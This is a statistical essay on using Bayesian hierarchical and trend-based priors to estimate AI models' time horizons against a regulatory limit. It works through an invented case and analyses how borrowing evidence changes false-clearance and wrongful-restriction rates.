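When the data contain little information about the spread, the estimate depends heavily on the analyst's prior for it. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, compared several priors that statisticians had regarded as neutral. One was a uniform prior, which treats every value of the spread as equally plausible beforehand. With only one or two groups, it gives no usable posterior and in effect puts the spread at infinity, so the groups share no information. With three or more groups it gives a usable posterior, but with fewer than about five it tends to overestimate the spread.

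Gelman's example used experiments at eight schools to estimate how much the benefit of coaching for the SAT, an American university admissions test, varied between schools. With a uniform prior, the analysis of all eight schools mostly supported spreads below 20 points, but an analysis of only the first three gave substantial probability to spreads above 100 points, which Gelman considered a realistic upper limit. A half-Cauchy prior, which peaks at zero and falls away slowly, removed most of those implausible values.

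The inverse-gamma prior, then a common default, can err in the other direction by making the spread too small. Data from a hierarchical model can never rule out a spread of zero, so a prior with a sharp peak near zero keeps that peak in the posterior. In the eight-schools example, Gelman found that the inverse-gamma prior underestimated the spread and pulled the schools' estimates too close together. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argued for replacing it with the half-Cauchy. Underestimating the spread gives a regulator false precision and can lead to false clearance, whereas too large a spread wastes information.

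Using a single best estimate of the spread is also risky because that estimate can be zero. If the five versions happened to deviate from their predictions by less than the measurement error, the subtraction would give a negative variance, which many methods would report as a spread of zero. The new model's own test would then have no effect on its estimated time horizon. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (Gelman, 2018) describes priors that keep the estimated spread above zero but allow it to come very close.

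A full Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible spreads. Suppose a regulator considers spreads of 0.5 and 1 doubling equally likely before the test, and again treats the 4-hour prediction as exact. The measured 6 hours makes the smaller spread slightly more likely, and the averaged probability that the horizon is 8 hours or more is about 6%. The interval ends below the 8-hour limit only if that probability is under 2.5%, so the model does not clear.

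By 2018 Gelman favoured a half-normal prior for the spread, the upper half of a bell curve centred on zero, with a scale of one unit. Measured in doublings, that prior has a median of 0.67, while a half-normal with a scale of 0.5 has a median of 0.34. Both look reasonable, but the new model's class changes at 0.51 doublings, which lies between the two medians, and data from five versions would do little to correct a poor choice. The regulator would have to set this prior before testing, along with the task list and the curve.

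### Which versions are comparable?

The common distribution rests on the assumption that the versions are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand sets one apart, so swapping their names would not change what an analyst expected of each. Exchangeable versions can still turn out to be very different.

The student notes *Modelos Jerarquicos* use the divorce rates of eight American states as an example. An analyst who does not know which states they are has no reason to expect a higher rate in one than in another. Once the analyst learns that one is Nevada, where divorce is known to be unusually common, the same prior no longer suits all eight. The analyst can add the known difference to the model or leave Nevada out. AI models also have known differences. One is release date, which the analyst can account for by predicting growth before comparing versions. Others depend on how the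 developer made the model.

A minor update should be close to its predecessor, so its prior should have less expected growth and a smaller spread than the prior for a typical release. But a version number is weak evidence that an update is minor. Opus 4.6 was nominally a small step from Opus 4.5, yet its measured horizon more than doubled. If a regulator had accepted the new model in the invented case as a minor update, with a prior centred on 2 hours and a spread of 0.25 doublings, the posterior would be 2.5 hours (1.8 to 3.4). That interval excludes the model's measured horizon of 6 hours. Because developers choose the version names, a rule for minor updates would need evidence of what had changed in training.

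A distilled model is usually a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one's outputs. An analyst would normally expect it to be weaker, so the two are not exchangeable. If the new model is distilled, a prior from full-sized versions will probably be centred too high. If the new model is full-sized, any distilled earlier versions will lower the prior's centre and widen its spread. For a new distilled model, the better comparison is with how earlier distilled models performed relative to the models they imitated.

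**A new training run** can change the data, the architecture and the amount of computation all at once. Small updates to the previous model show little about how far such a run might depart from expectations. The relevant comparisons are earlier steps between generations, but a single developer has few of them. Researchers who predict benchmark scores from model size face the same shortage. They often fit their curves to only three to five models from the same family, according to earlier work quoted in *Sloth* (2024).

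**Another developer's model** may differ in ways that outsiders cannot see. According to *Sloth*, ignoring differences between model families makes predictions less accurate but easier to apply to new families. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises an earlier method at the other extreme, which gave every combination of family and benchmark its own coefficient, for fitting poorly and predicting weakly.

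A hierarchical prior can take a middle course by adding a level for developers, so that versions vary around their developer's average and developers vary around an overall average. One result gives some reason to expect this to work near the frontier. According to tdko, xAI's Grok 4 had a measured time horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes on METR's original suite. That is within a quarter of a doubling of a line between o3 and GPT-5. But Grok 4 held the record before GPT-5, so its result is weak evidence about developers further behind.

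The extra level gives a developer with no earlier models a wider prior. If versions vary by 0.5 doublings around their developer's average and developers' averages also vary by 0.5, that prior has a standard deviation of 0.71 doublings. With the same 4-hour prediction and the same measured 6 hours, the new developer's interval would be 3.0 to 9.2 hours, while an established developer with a well-known average would get 3.0 to 7.9 hours. Only the established developer's model would be cleared, despite identical test results. The statistical reason is sound, but a regulator would have to defend the unequal treatment.

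### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

AI evaluators already use hierarchical models, mostly to pool results across tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the most developed framework. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to three sets of results.

The first came from one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The analysis treated the two subject areas as draws from a common distribution. It estimated a success rate of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The overall estimate was midway between the two, whereas a simple average of all the answers would have been closer to the reasoning rate because there were more reasoning questions.

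Pooling hardly changed the precision, because each area already had over a thousand answers. Luettgau and colleagues report that conventional error bars were much narrower than theirs, but the conventional bars showed one standard error, which covers about 68%, while theirs showed a 95% interval. A conventional 95% interval for the coding score would run from 44% to 50%, almost the same as theirs.

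The prior for the spread was a half-normal with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which puts 95% of its probability on spreads below 0.2. The coding and reasoning estimates were each about 0.9 from their midpoint. The sample was large enough to outweigh the prior, but with only 20 questions in each area, the prior would have closed most of the gap between the two estimates. A regulator who used this default for a handful of model versions would be assuming in advance that they hardly differ.

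The second analysis added GPT-4o and divided each subject area into two benchmarks. It pooled results across models, areas and benchmarks. Like conventional tests, it found that the two models differed on one coding benchmark and one reasoning benchmark. The estimates for individual benchmarks moved slightly towards the averages for their subject areas.

The third analysis is closer to time-horizon testing. Four AI models made repeated attempts at 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, producing 11,650 results. Most tasks had success rates of 0% or 100%. A beta-binomial model, the kind Nguyen and Fithian used for METR's repeated runs, fitted these results better than an ordinary binomial model. The analysis also found that more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

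Later studies have also pooled across tasks or questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices on five tasks, some with help from a language model and others with only the internet. It used cross-validation to choose a hierarchical model over one with separate effects for each task. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pools across an evaluation's questions to decide when further runs are no longer worth their cost.

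None of these analyses tests whether a developer's earlier versions improve the estimate for its next one. Luettgau and colleagues suggest a possible extension that would predict a model's capabilities from those of another model in the same family. The closest work on time horizons is *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which estimates all the models' abilities together as a function of release date, though its purpose was to compare growth curves.

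## Can the frontier trend or training compute supply the prior?

Few developers have released enough measured models to show how fast their models' horizons grow. The frontier trend, a growth curve through the most capable models' horizons, uses results from many developers. The amount of computation used in training can also help predict a model's horizon. Either can supply a trend prior, centred on the horizon that a growth curve predicts for the new model.

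### Where the width comes from

The 4-hour prediction in the invented case is a trend prior of the simplest kind. Let *y*<sub>0</sub> be the base-2 logarithm of the predecessor's measured horizon, *g* the growth rate in doublings per month and Δ the number of months between the releases. The prior's centre and variance are

$$\mu = y_0 + g\Delta, \qquad \text{variance} = s_0^2 + \Delta^2\sigma_g^2 + \tau^2 .$$

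In the invented case *y*<sub>0</sub> and *g*Δ are both 1, so the centre is 2, or 4 hours.

The variance has three parts. The first is the predecessor's measurement error, *s*<sub>0</sub>, which is 0.51 doublings. The second is the scatter around the trend, *τ*, which is again the between-version spread of 0.5 doublings from the previous section. These two alone give that section's standard deviation of 0.71 doublings and interval of 3.0 to 9.2 hours, with about a 7% chance that the model is at or above the limit.

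The remaining part is uncertainty about the growth rate, *σ<sub>g</sub>*. For models released since 2023, METR gives a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. Over seven months, that works out to 1.3 to 2.0 doublings, or a standard deviation of about 0.17. Because the parts add as squares, including this one raises the prior's standard deviation only from 0.71 to 0.73 and the upper end of the interval from 9.2 to 9.3 hours.

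That is too optimistic, though. METR's interval covers how much the doubling time would change with a new set of tasks, but not how much it would change with a different choice of years to fit, which matters far more.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in seven months | Prediction from a 2-hour predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 1.1 doublings | 4.2 h |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 1.6 doublings | 6.2 h |
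| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 2.4 doublings | 10.6 h |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 1.9 doublings | 7.7 h |

The last row uses the rate that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. The seven-month rate in the invented case is slow by recent standards, and any of the faster rates would move the estimate closer to the limit. If an analyst kept the 4-hour centre but allowed for an uncertainty of 0.5 doublings in growth over the seven months, the prior would have a standard deviation of 0.87 and the interval would run from 3.0 to 9.8 hours.

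Fitting a line through many earlier models averages out some of the predecessor's measurement error, but the gain is small. If a regulator has eleven earlier frontier models, the number METR re-estimated on its early 2026 suite, evenly spaced in time and each with the same error and scatter as above, the line's prediction for the next release has a standard error of 0.46 doublings, compared with 0.51 for a single predecessor. The gain is small because the next release lies beyond the end of the data, where an error in the slope has the most effect. Adding the new model's own scatter gives a prior with a standard deviation of 0.68 doublings and an interval of 3.0 to 9.0 hours. Even with unlimited earlier models, the scatter would remain and the interval would end at 7.9 hours. These calculations treat the earlier models' errors as independent, although they are not.

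### Letting the growth rate change

A straight line also assumes that growth never speeds up or slows down. A state-space model drops that assumption. It treats the current level and the current growth rate as hidden quantities that can both drift, and each new measurement as a noisy reading of the level. With releases seven months apart and growth counted in doublings per release,

$$\ell_k = \ell_{k-1} + g_{k-1} + u_k, \qquad g_k = g_{k-1} + v_k, \qquad y_k = \ell_k + e_k .$$

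Here *ℓ* is the level, *g* the growth rate and *y* the measured horizon, all on the log2 scale. The terms *u* and *v* are random changes in level and growth, and *e* is measurement error. Such models assume less about the trend's shape than a fitted curve does, according to *Review of Time Series Forecasting Methods and Their Applications to Particle Accelerators* (2022).

The standard way to estimate the hidden quantities is the Kalman filter, which *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (2024) describes as a repeated pair of steps. The first step predicts the new level and its variance from the last estimates. The second corrects the prediction with the new measurement. Banks have a similar problem when they forecast loan defaults from uncertain economic forecasts, and *Stabilising Lifetime PD Models under Forecast Uncertainty* (2025) sets out the full recursion for that case. The size of each correction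 depends on a pair of weights called gains:

$$K_\ell = \frac{P_{\ell\ell}}{P_{\ell\ell}+s^2}, \qquad K_g = \frac{P_{\ell g}}{P_{\ell\ell}+s^2} .$$

*P<sub>ℓℓ</sub>* is the variance of the predicted level, *P<sub>ℓg</sub>* is its covariance with the growth rate, and *s* is the measurement error of the new test. The first gain is the same as the weight *w* from the previous section. The second gain lets a surprising test result change the estimated growth rate too.

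In the invented case, with an uncertainty of 0.5 doublings in the growth rate, the predicted level has a variance of 0.76 and a covariance with the growth rate of 0.25. The gains are 0.75 for the level and 0.25 for the growth rate. The new model measured 0.585 doublings above its prediction, so the filter raises the level from 4 hours to 5.4 and the growth rate from 1 doubling per seven months to 1.14. It would then predict 12 hours for a successor seven months later, compared with 10.8 hours if the growth rate were held at 1.

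The analyst still has to choose how much the level and the growth rate can drift. The filter therefore needs two spreads, and the previous section showed that a handful of releases gives little information about even one. A single high result may come from a one-off jump, after which growth continues at the old rate, or from faster growth that will continue. The filter divides the unexpected part of the result between the two according to the variances the analyst chose.

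Recent data from Anthropic show how hard it is to separate a one-time jump from faster growth. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of general capability, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data quite well. The two readings give nearly the same estimates for today's models but different forecasts for the next ones. Outsiders are poorly placed to choose between them because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

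### Four curves through the same points

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* models the growth of ability over time with four curves. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve makes growth accelerate, a power law can curve upward or downward, and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

All four fit the past about equally well. The comparison uses a score for predicting each observation from the others, and the four scores differ by at most about 6 points. The forecasts are another matter:

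| Curve | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves differ by 10 months on the first date and 31 months on the second. The data barely favour any of the curves, so the choice between them depends on the analyst's prior, as the post points out.

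METR defends the exponential, which fitted its original data, from 2019 to early 2025, much better than a horizon that grew by equal amounts or a hyperbolic curve that shoots up to infinity. METR also sees no evidence of a slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling, and notes that small changes in the data would move an estimated ceiling a lot. A commenter from METR guessed that the linear curve and a power law that bends slightly upward would fit best over the whole period. But when the post's author added the older models, the scores came even closer together, within about 3 points. The older models also introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fitted well.

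A regulator predicting only the next release can mostly ignore this dispute. If two curves have the same level and growth rate at the last data point, the gap between them afterwards comes only from their curvature and grows with the square of the time elapsed. Suppose two analysts agree that the time horizon is now doubling every seven months. One expects that rate to stay constant, while the other expects it to rise steadily, gaining 0.2 doublings per seven months over each seven-month period. Their forecasts for a release seven months away differ by 0.1 doublings, 4.0 hours against 4.3. For a release 35 months away, they differ by 2.5 doublings, nearly a factor of six.

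A prediction a short step ahead can still be wrong if the assumed growth rate is wrong or there is a sudden jump. The step is also not always short, because METR skips some releases and regards measurements above 16 hours on its older suite as unreliable. If the last reliable measurement is three releases old, the regulator is extrapolating, and the shape of the curve matters again.

### Training compute as a predictor

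Release dates are a crude guide to what went into a model. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used, seems closer to the cause. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how the two might be connected. They let the horizon *Y* depend on training compute *C* multiplied by a factor *A* for the quality of the algorithms. If the dependence is a power law, then

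$$\log Y = \alpha + \gamma(\log C + \log A).$$

They estimate *γ* at about 0.45. With the same algorithms, doubling compute therefore adds 0.45 doublings to the horizon, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. From this assumption and the steady growth of compute and the horizon up to 2025, they conclude that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

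Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models within each family differ in compute but share their algorithms. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points. Correcting for models trained with an inefficient ratio of data to size raised this to 95%. However, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements on Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. The relation also flattened somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive. The slope was similar across the two families but the starting levels were not, so a regulator could use compute to predict the difference between two related models better than the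 horizon of an unfamiliar one.

Knowing a model's training compute improves a prior based on the trend only when that compute is unusual, because a trend over release dates already includes the normal growth in compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the acceleration since 2024, puts that growth at three- to fourfold a year, or about a doubling every seven months. In the invented case, the prior's centre would rise from 4 hours to 5.5 if the new model had used four times its predecessor's compute instead of the usual two, and would fall to 2.9 if it had used the same amount as its predecessor.

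These adjustments require knowing the training compute, which leading developers often do not disclose. To reconstruct OpenAI's spending, Whitfill and colleagues combined tax filings with outside estimates, then guessed which chips the company had used, what they cost and how fully they were used. If such an estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the predicted horizon is off by 0.72 doublings, which is more than the scatter the compute figure was supposed to explain. A regulator with the power to demand the true figure would avoid this problem, but three others would remain.

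After a general first phase of training, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which models practise on tasks whose answers a computer can check. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, with no matching acceleration in compute. At Whitfill and colleagues' slope, a 3.5-fold annual increase in compute explains roughly half of the growth on the old trend, which doubled every seven months, but only a quarter at the newer rate. One explanation is that reinforcement learning started from such a small share of total compute that developers could expand it very quickly. Another forum post, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, argues that this would be a one-time gain, moving the long-run trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons* expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but the 3.6-month doubling time in November 2026 shows no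 sign of one yet. Whether or not growth slows, two models with the same total compute could have quite different horizons if their developers divided it differently between the two phases.

A model can also use more computation during inference, by reasoning for longer or making more attempts at a task. This changes the measured horizon without changing the training compute. METR caps the tokens (units of text) in each run and checks that the cap was high enough. A prior based on training compute would have to assume a similar allowance, and Whitfill and colleagues' compute series excludes inference.

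Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make a given amount of compute about 3.5 times as effective each year (95% interval about 2 to 37). They infer this from the growth in horizons that compute does not explain. Compute figures for models trained a year apart are therefore hard to compare.

Their theory also assumes that research is limited by compute for experiments and not by the supply of researchers, human or AI. They found that if human labour mattered too, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Acceleration caused by AI systems doing the research challenges the theory more, because the assumption rules it out. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts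 for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, a compute relation fitted to the years up to 2025 will predict horizons that are too short, and a prior built on it will tend towards false clearance.

### Prediction from other benchmarks

Scores on other tests are a different sort of evidence because they come from the new model itself. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. It is designed to compare models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to become too easy. The index has no natural unit, so an analyst converts it to hours by fitting a line between earlier models' scores and the logarithms of their METR horizons. Earlier models are used only to fit this line. Two new models with the same score get the same prediction, whoever made them, which removes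 much of the unfairness of a prior based on a predecessor.

Epoch AI's fit had an *R*² of 0.92, as Aigazine reported, meaning that the index accounted for 92% of the variation in horizons. The fit is less useful for a borderline case than this figure suggests, because the horizons span several doublings. If their standard deviation is 2 doublings, an *R*² of 0.92 leaves errors of about 0.57 doublings, slightly worse than the scatter assumed for the trend. The fit predicted 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes. The difference is 0.9 doublings, though some of it may be error in METR's measurement.

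A conversion fitted to one developer's models can look much tighter. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used AECI values read off a published chart and obtained an *R*² above 0.99. It predicted 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic then recalculated the index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, and the same method gave 15.4 and 33.8 hours, according to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. Both predictions fell by more than a quarter of a doubling, although neither model had changed.

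These predictions are hard to check. Both figures for Mythos Preview exceed the 16 hours that METR's suite could measure reliably, and as of May 2026 METR had published no horizon for Opus 4.7. The closest available comparison is for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, which the first analysis predicted to be 5.5 hours and METR measured as 3 hours 6 minutes. However, METR tested an earlier version than the one Anthropic scored.

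The choice of benchmarks can matter even more when scores are missing. In February 2026 a forum writer estimated horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex by adding four benchmarks to the ECI and fitting the conversion from index to horizon on eight models that METR had measured. The two new models had only one benchmark in common. The first fit put Opus 4.6 far ahead, mainly because of its score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, and adding it to the fit made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and another benchmark harder. The refitted index ranked GPT-5.3 Codex slightly above Opus 4.6. The writer also suspected that developers had published the scores that made their models look good. Under a legal limit, a developer near the threshold would instead have an incentive to publish the benchmarks on which its model did badly.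 A regulator using this method would have to fix the list of benchmarks and require scores on all of them.

The conversion also holds only for the tasks used to fit it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google released on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam takes this as evidence that the extrapolations are badly wrong about real work. The gap matters less for a prior on METR's test, because METR designed its tasks to be tidier than most real work. But a statute that defined its limit by real work could not use a conversion fitted to METR's suite.

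### Models behind the frontier

A frontier trend describes the best models at each date, and most releases are not the best. When METR moved to its larger suite, it left out some older models because they had been far from the frontier and were unlikely to change the trend. The resulting curve is a reasonable centre for the prior when a model is expected to set a record, but it is too high for other models.

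Even a leading developer's model can fall well below the frontier trend. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 1 minute on the larger suite. At METR's 131-day doubling time, a frontier model released about five weeks later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, would have had a horizon of about 2 hours 26 minutes. METR measured 1 hour 41 minutes for Opus 4, about half a doubling less.

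The prior in the invented case avoids most of this error because it starts from the developer's own previous model and takes only the growth rate from the frontier. Suppose the regulator had also taken the starting level from the frontier when the best models had reached 16 hours. With a standard deviation of 0.71 doublings, that prior would raise the estimate from the measured 6 hours to 8.4, putting the model above the limit because other companies had built better ones.

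Borrowing only the frontier's growth rate is safer, but a developer behind the frontier may not improve at that rate. It may catch up quickly by copying published methods or training on a stronger model's outputs, or it may fall further behind for lack of compute. Its own earlier releases are the best evidence of which is happening, but there are usually few of them. The scatter around the trend should be wider for such a developer than for record-setting models.

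Opus 4.6's time horizon was measured at about 12 hours in early 2026, and by November Kinniment and colleagues had measured public models at up to 27 hours on their new tasks. A new frontier model would probably be well above an 8-hour limit, so its class would rarely be in doubt. The models with time horizons still close to the limit are mostly smaller, cheaper or from developers further behind, and the frontier trend was not fitted to them.

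## What happens to error rates when evidence is borrowed?

Any prior, whether from a predecessor, the frontier trend or training compute, changes how often a regulator misclassifies models. Suppose the regulator classifies a model as below the limit when the upper end of its 95% interval is under 8 hours.

Without borrowing, the upper end of the interval is one doubling above the measured horizon, so a model clears if its measured horizon is under 4 hours. A model whose true horizon is 8 hours clears only if its measurement is a full doubling (1.96 standard deviations) too low, which happens 2.5% of the time. A model whose true horizon is 4 hours is equally likely to measure above or below 4 hours, so it clears half the time.

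Now add the prior centred on 4 hours with a spread of 0.5 doublings. The posterior mean is 2 + 0.49(*y* − 2), where *y* is the base-2 logarithm of the measured horizon, and the upper end of the interval is 0.70 doublings above it. The model clears if

$$2 + 0.49(y-2) + 0.70 < 3, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad y < 2.61 .$$

The cutoff rises from 4 hours to 6.1, which is why the new model's 6 hours just clears. The two probabilities follow from the normal distribution of the measurement error, with Φ for the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value:

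$$P(\text{clears}\mid 8\text{ h}) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2.61-3}{0.51}\right)=22\%, \qquad P(\text{clears}\mid 4\text{ h}) = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2.61-2}{0.51}\right)=88\% .$$

Borrowing raises the chance of correctly clearing a model that matches the prediction from 50% to 88%. It also raises the chance of falsely clearing a model exactly at the limit from 2.5% to 22%. The chance of a false clearance is lower for stronger models, but at a true horizon of 12 hours it is still 2.8%, compared with 0.1% using the test alone.

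| Between-version spread (doublings) | Model clears if it measures under | False clearance at a true 8 h | Correct clearance at a true 4 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30 h | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 6.1 h | 22% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 4.8 h | 7% | 69% |
| 1 | 4.4 h | 5% | 61% |
| no limit | 4 h | 2.5% | 50% |

With a prior spread of 0.25 doublings, the test hardly matters, because a model could measure 29 hours and still be cleared under an 8-hour limit. If the regulator allows for the error in the predecessor's measurement, the prior widens to 0.71 doublings. A model whose true horizon is exactly 8 hours is then wrongly cleared about 8% of the time, and one whose true horizon is 4 hours is correctly cleared 71% of the time.

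### Why a stricter threshold cancels the gain

The regulator could keep the prior and demand more certainty before clearing a model. For a model with a horizon of exactly 8 hours, the chance of false clearance depends only on the cutoff, so returning it to 2.5% requires moving the cutoff back to a measured 4 hours. At that measurement, the posterior probability of a horizon of 8 hours or more is 0.26%. The regulator would therefore have to require a probability below 0.26% instead of 2.5%, which is equivalent to using a 99.5% interval. Every model would then get the same class as it would with no prior.

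The rule with the prior clears exactly the same models as a rule that ignores the prior and uses a 55% interval. A regulator willing to accept a 22% false clearance rate at the limit could therefore get the same 88% correct clearance rate by openly lowering the confidence level.

Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) proved a general version of this result in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*. In a drug trial, a type I error is a conclusion that an ineffective drug works, and power is the chance of detecting a drug that does work. Here they correspond to false clearance and correct clearance. Because the earlier results are already known when the new trial begins, any borrowing method, however elaborate, amounts to a list of new results that lead to approval. Many one-sided questions have a uniformly most powerful test, meaning that no other rule with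 the same type I error rate has more power at any true value. A borrowing rule held to that error rate can therefore at best match that test's power.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues give the example of a trial of 40 children in which doctors want to show a response rate above 20%. Without borrowing, the trial succeeds if at least 13 children respond, which gives a type I error rate of 4.3%. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults had responded. Borrowing from the adults lowered the requirement to 12 or 11 children, depending on the method, and even a requirement of 12 roughly doubles the type I error rate, to 8.8%. When they raised the required posterior probability enough to restore the original error rate, each of the standard methods again required 13 children, and methods that borrow less when old and new results disagree did no better.

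The result assumes that the earlier results are fixed and independent of the new ones, and that a uniformly most powerful test exists. It also caps the error rate for a model exactly at the limit, however improbable such a model is. If the earlier data were also random and came from the same distribution as the new data, borrowing could increase power, but Kopp-Schneider and colleagues point out that this would amount to analysing both sets as one trial. The invented case meets the conditions because its errors are normal with a known standard deviation and the question is one-sided. Real time horizons meet them only roughly, because versions share tasks and therefore errors.

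The proof also assumes that analysts already know how test results depend on the true value. Borrowing a common slope or task difficulties from other AI models improves that knowledge, so the proof does not rule out gains from such borrowing. Similarly, in trials with a control group, a better estimate of how untreated patients fare makes the comparison with treated patients more precise. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, found that borrowing data on past control patients can reduce type I errors and increase power together, provided the past patients closely resemble the current ones. If they differ enough, the type I error rate can approach 100%. In a trial with a single treated group, a fixed prior has only the effect of choosing a different error rate. A prior on the new model's horizon is like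 the single-group case, while a common slope is more like data on control patients. Borrowing the slope could therefore reduce both kinds of error, as long as the new model shares it.

Some researchers knowingly accept the higher error rate. *Bayesian methods*, which describes the planned analysis of a sepsis trial called Tigris, proposes a prior that favours the treatment. It says that the chance of wrongly finding a benefit would exceed 5%, and that requiring 99% certainty instead of 95% would cancel the gain in power. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues argue that researchers who want the benefits of borrowing have to give up strict control of type I error, and should ask whether the earlier evidence is trustworthy.

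### Which error should the regulator control?

The 22% figure describes a model that is improbable under the prior, which implies that only 2.3% of models have a horizon of 8 hours or more. Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial*, object to calculations of this kind, which hold both the true value and the earlier data fixed. They argue that if the earlier data really are informative about the true value, the two cannot be set independently, and a large conflict between them means the statistical model is wrong. They would rather build possible differences into that model than adjust the threshold for a decision. That is good advice for an analyst, but a regulator cannot ignore the improbable case, because AI models that improved more than anyone predicted are among the models a limit is meant to catch.

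In November 2026 the trial statistician Kert Viele argued in *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?* that the answer depends on which error one wants to control. Viele compares this to choosing between two operations for patients of two types that surgeons cannot tell apart. One operation has a death rate of 2.5% for both types. The other has a death rate of 1.0% for the first type and 2.6% for the second. A 2.5% cap on the worst-case death rate would rule out the second operation, even though it would cause fewer deaths overall unless more than about 94% of patients were of the second type. Viele argues that borrowing data on control patients can likewise be the better choice if the aim is to reach fewer wrong conclusions in total.

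Borrowing evidence can improve both the average type I error rate and the average power, but borrowing too much makes both worse. In *The use of synthetic or external data in clinical trials*, Viele (2023) started from a trial with 150 patients in each group, a type I error rate of 2.5% and 80% power, then halved the control group and added 150 outside control patients, each counted as half a patient. If the outside patients' response rate was off by up to 5 percentage points in either direction, with every value equally likely, the average type I error rate was 2.2% and the average power 80.3%, with a quarter fewer patients in the trial. Replacing the whole control group with outside patients gave an average type I error rate of 4.3% and average power of 76.5%.

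Viele applies the newer argument only to control patients. To see whether it also holds for a regulator who classifies many models, suppose there are 1,000 models whose true horizons scatter around a predicted value with a spread of 0.5 doublings, and each measurement has the usual error of 0.51. A model is "wrongly restricted" if its true horizon is below the limit but it fails to clear.

| Predicted horizons | Are the predictions right? | Wrongly cleared: test alone | Wrongly cleared: with prior | Wrongly restricted: test alone | Wrongly restricted: with prior |
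|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 h | yes | 0.3 | 3 | 478 | 176 |
| All 4 h | one doubling too low | 3 | 44 | 423 | 251 |
| Half 2 h, half 8 h | yes | 2 | 0.2 | 252 | 239 |
| Half 2 h, half 8 h | one doubling too low | 0.7 | 9 | 250 | 14 |

When the prediction is the same for every model, the prior only loosens the cutoff. About 300 fewer models are restricted unnecessarily, but three more are falsely cleared. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

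The third row supports Viele. When predictions differ between models, the regulator can be lenient with models that are very unlikely to reach the limit and strict with the rest. A model predicted at 2 hours clears if it measures under 12.6 hours, while a model predicted at 8 hours must measure under 3.0 hours. Both kinds of error become rarer. Kopp-Schneider's result still holds for each model separately, and the improvement comes from letting the error rate differ between models.

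Borrowing evidence affects individual models very differently, though. If a model predicted at 2 hours actually has a horizon of 8, its chance of false clearance is 90%. If a model predicted at 8 hours actually has a horizon of 4, its chance of clearing falls from 50% to 20%, so other models' results put its developer at a disadvantage.

The gain also disappears if the predictions are one doubling too low, and false clearances are then about 13 times as common as with the test alone. An error of that size is plausible, because growth at the rate measured in November 2026 would raise the 4-hour prediction by almost a doubling. The error would not average out over many models, because an outdated growth rate makes all the predictions too low.

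### Coverage for each model and coverage on average

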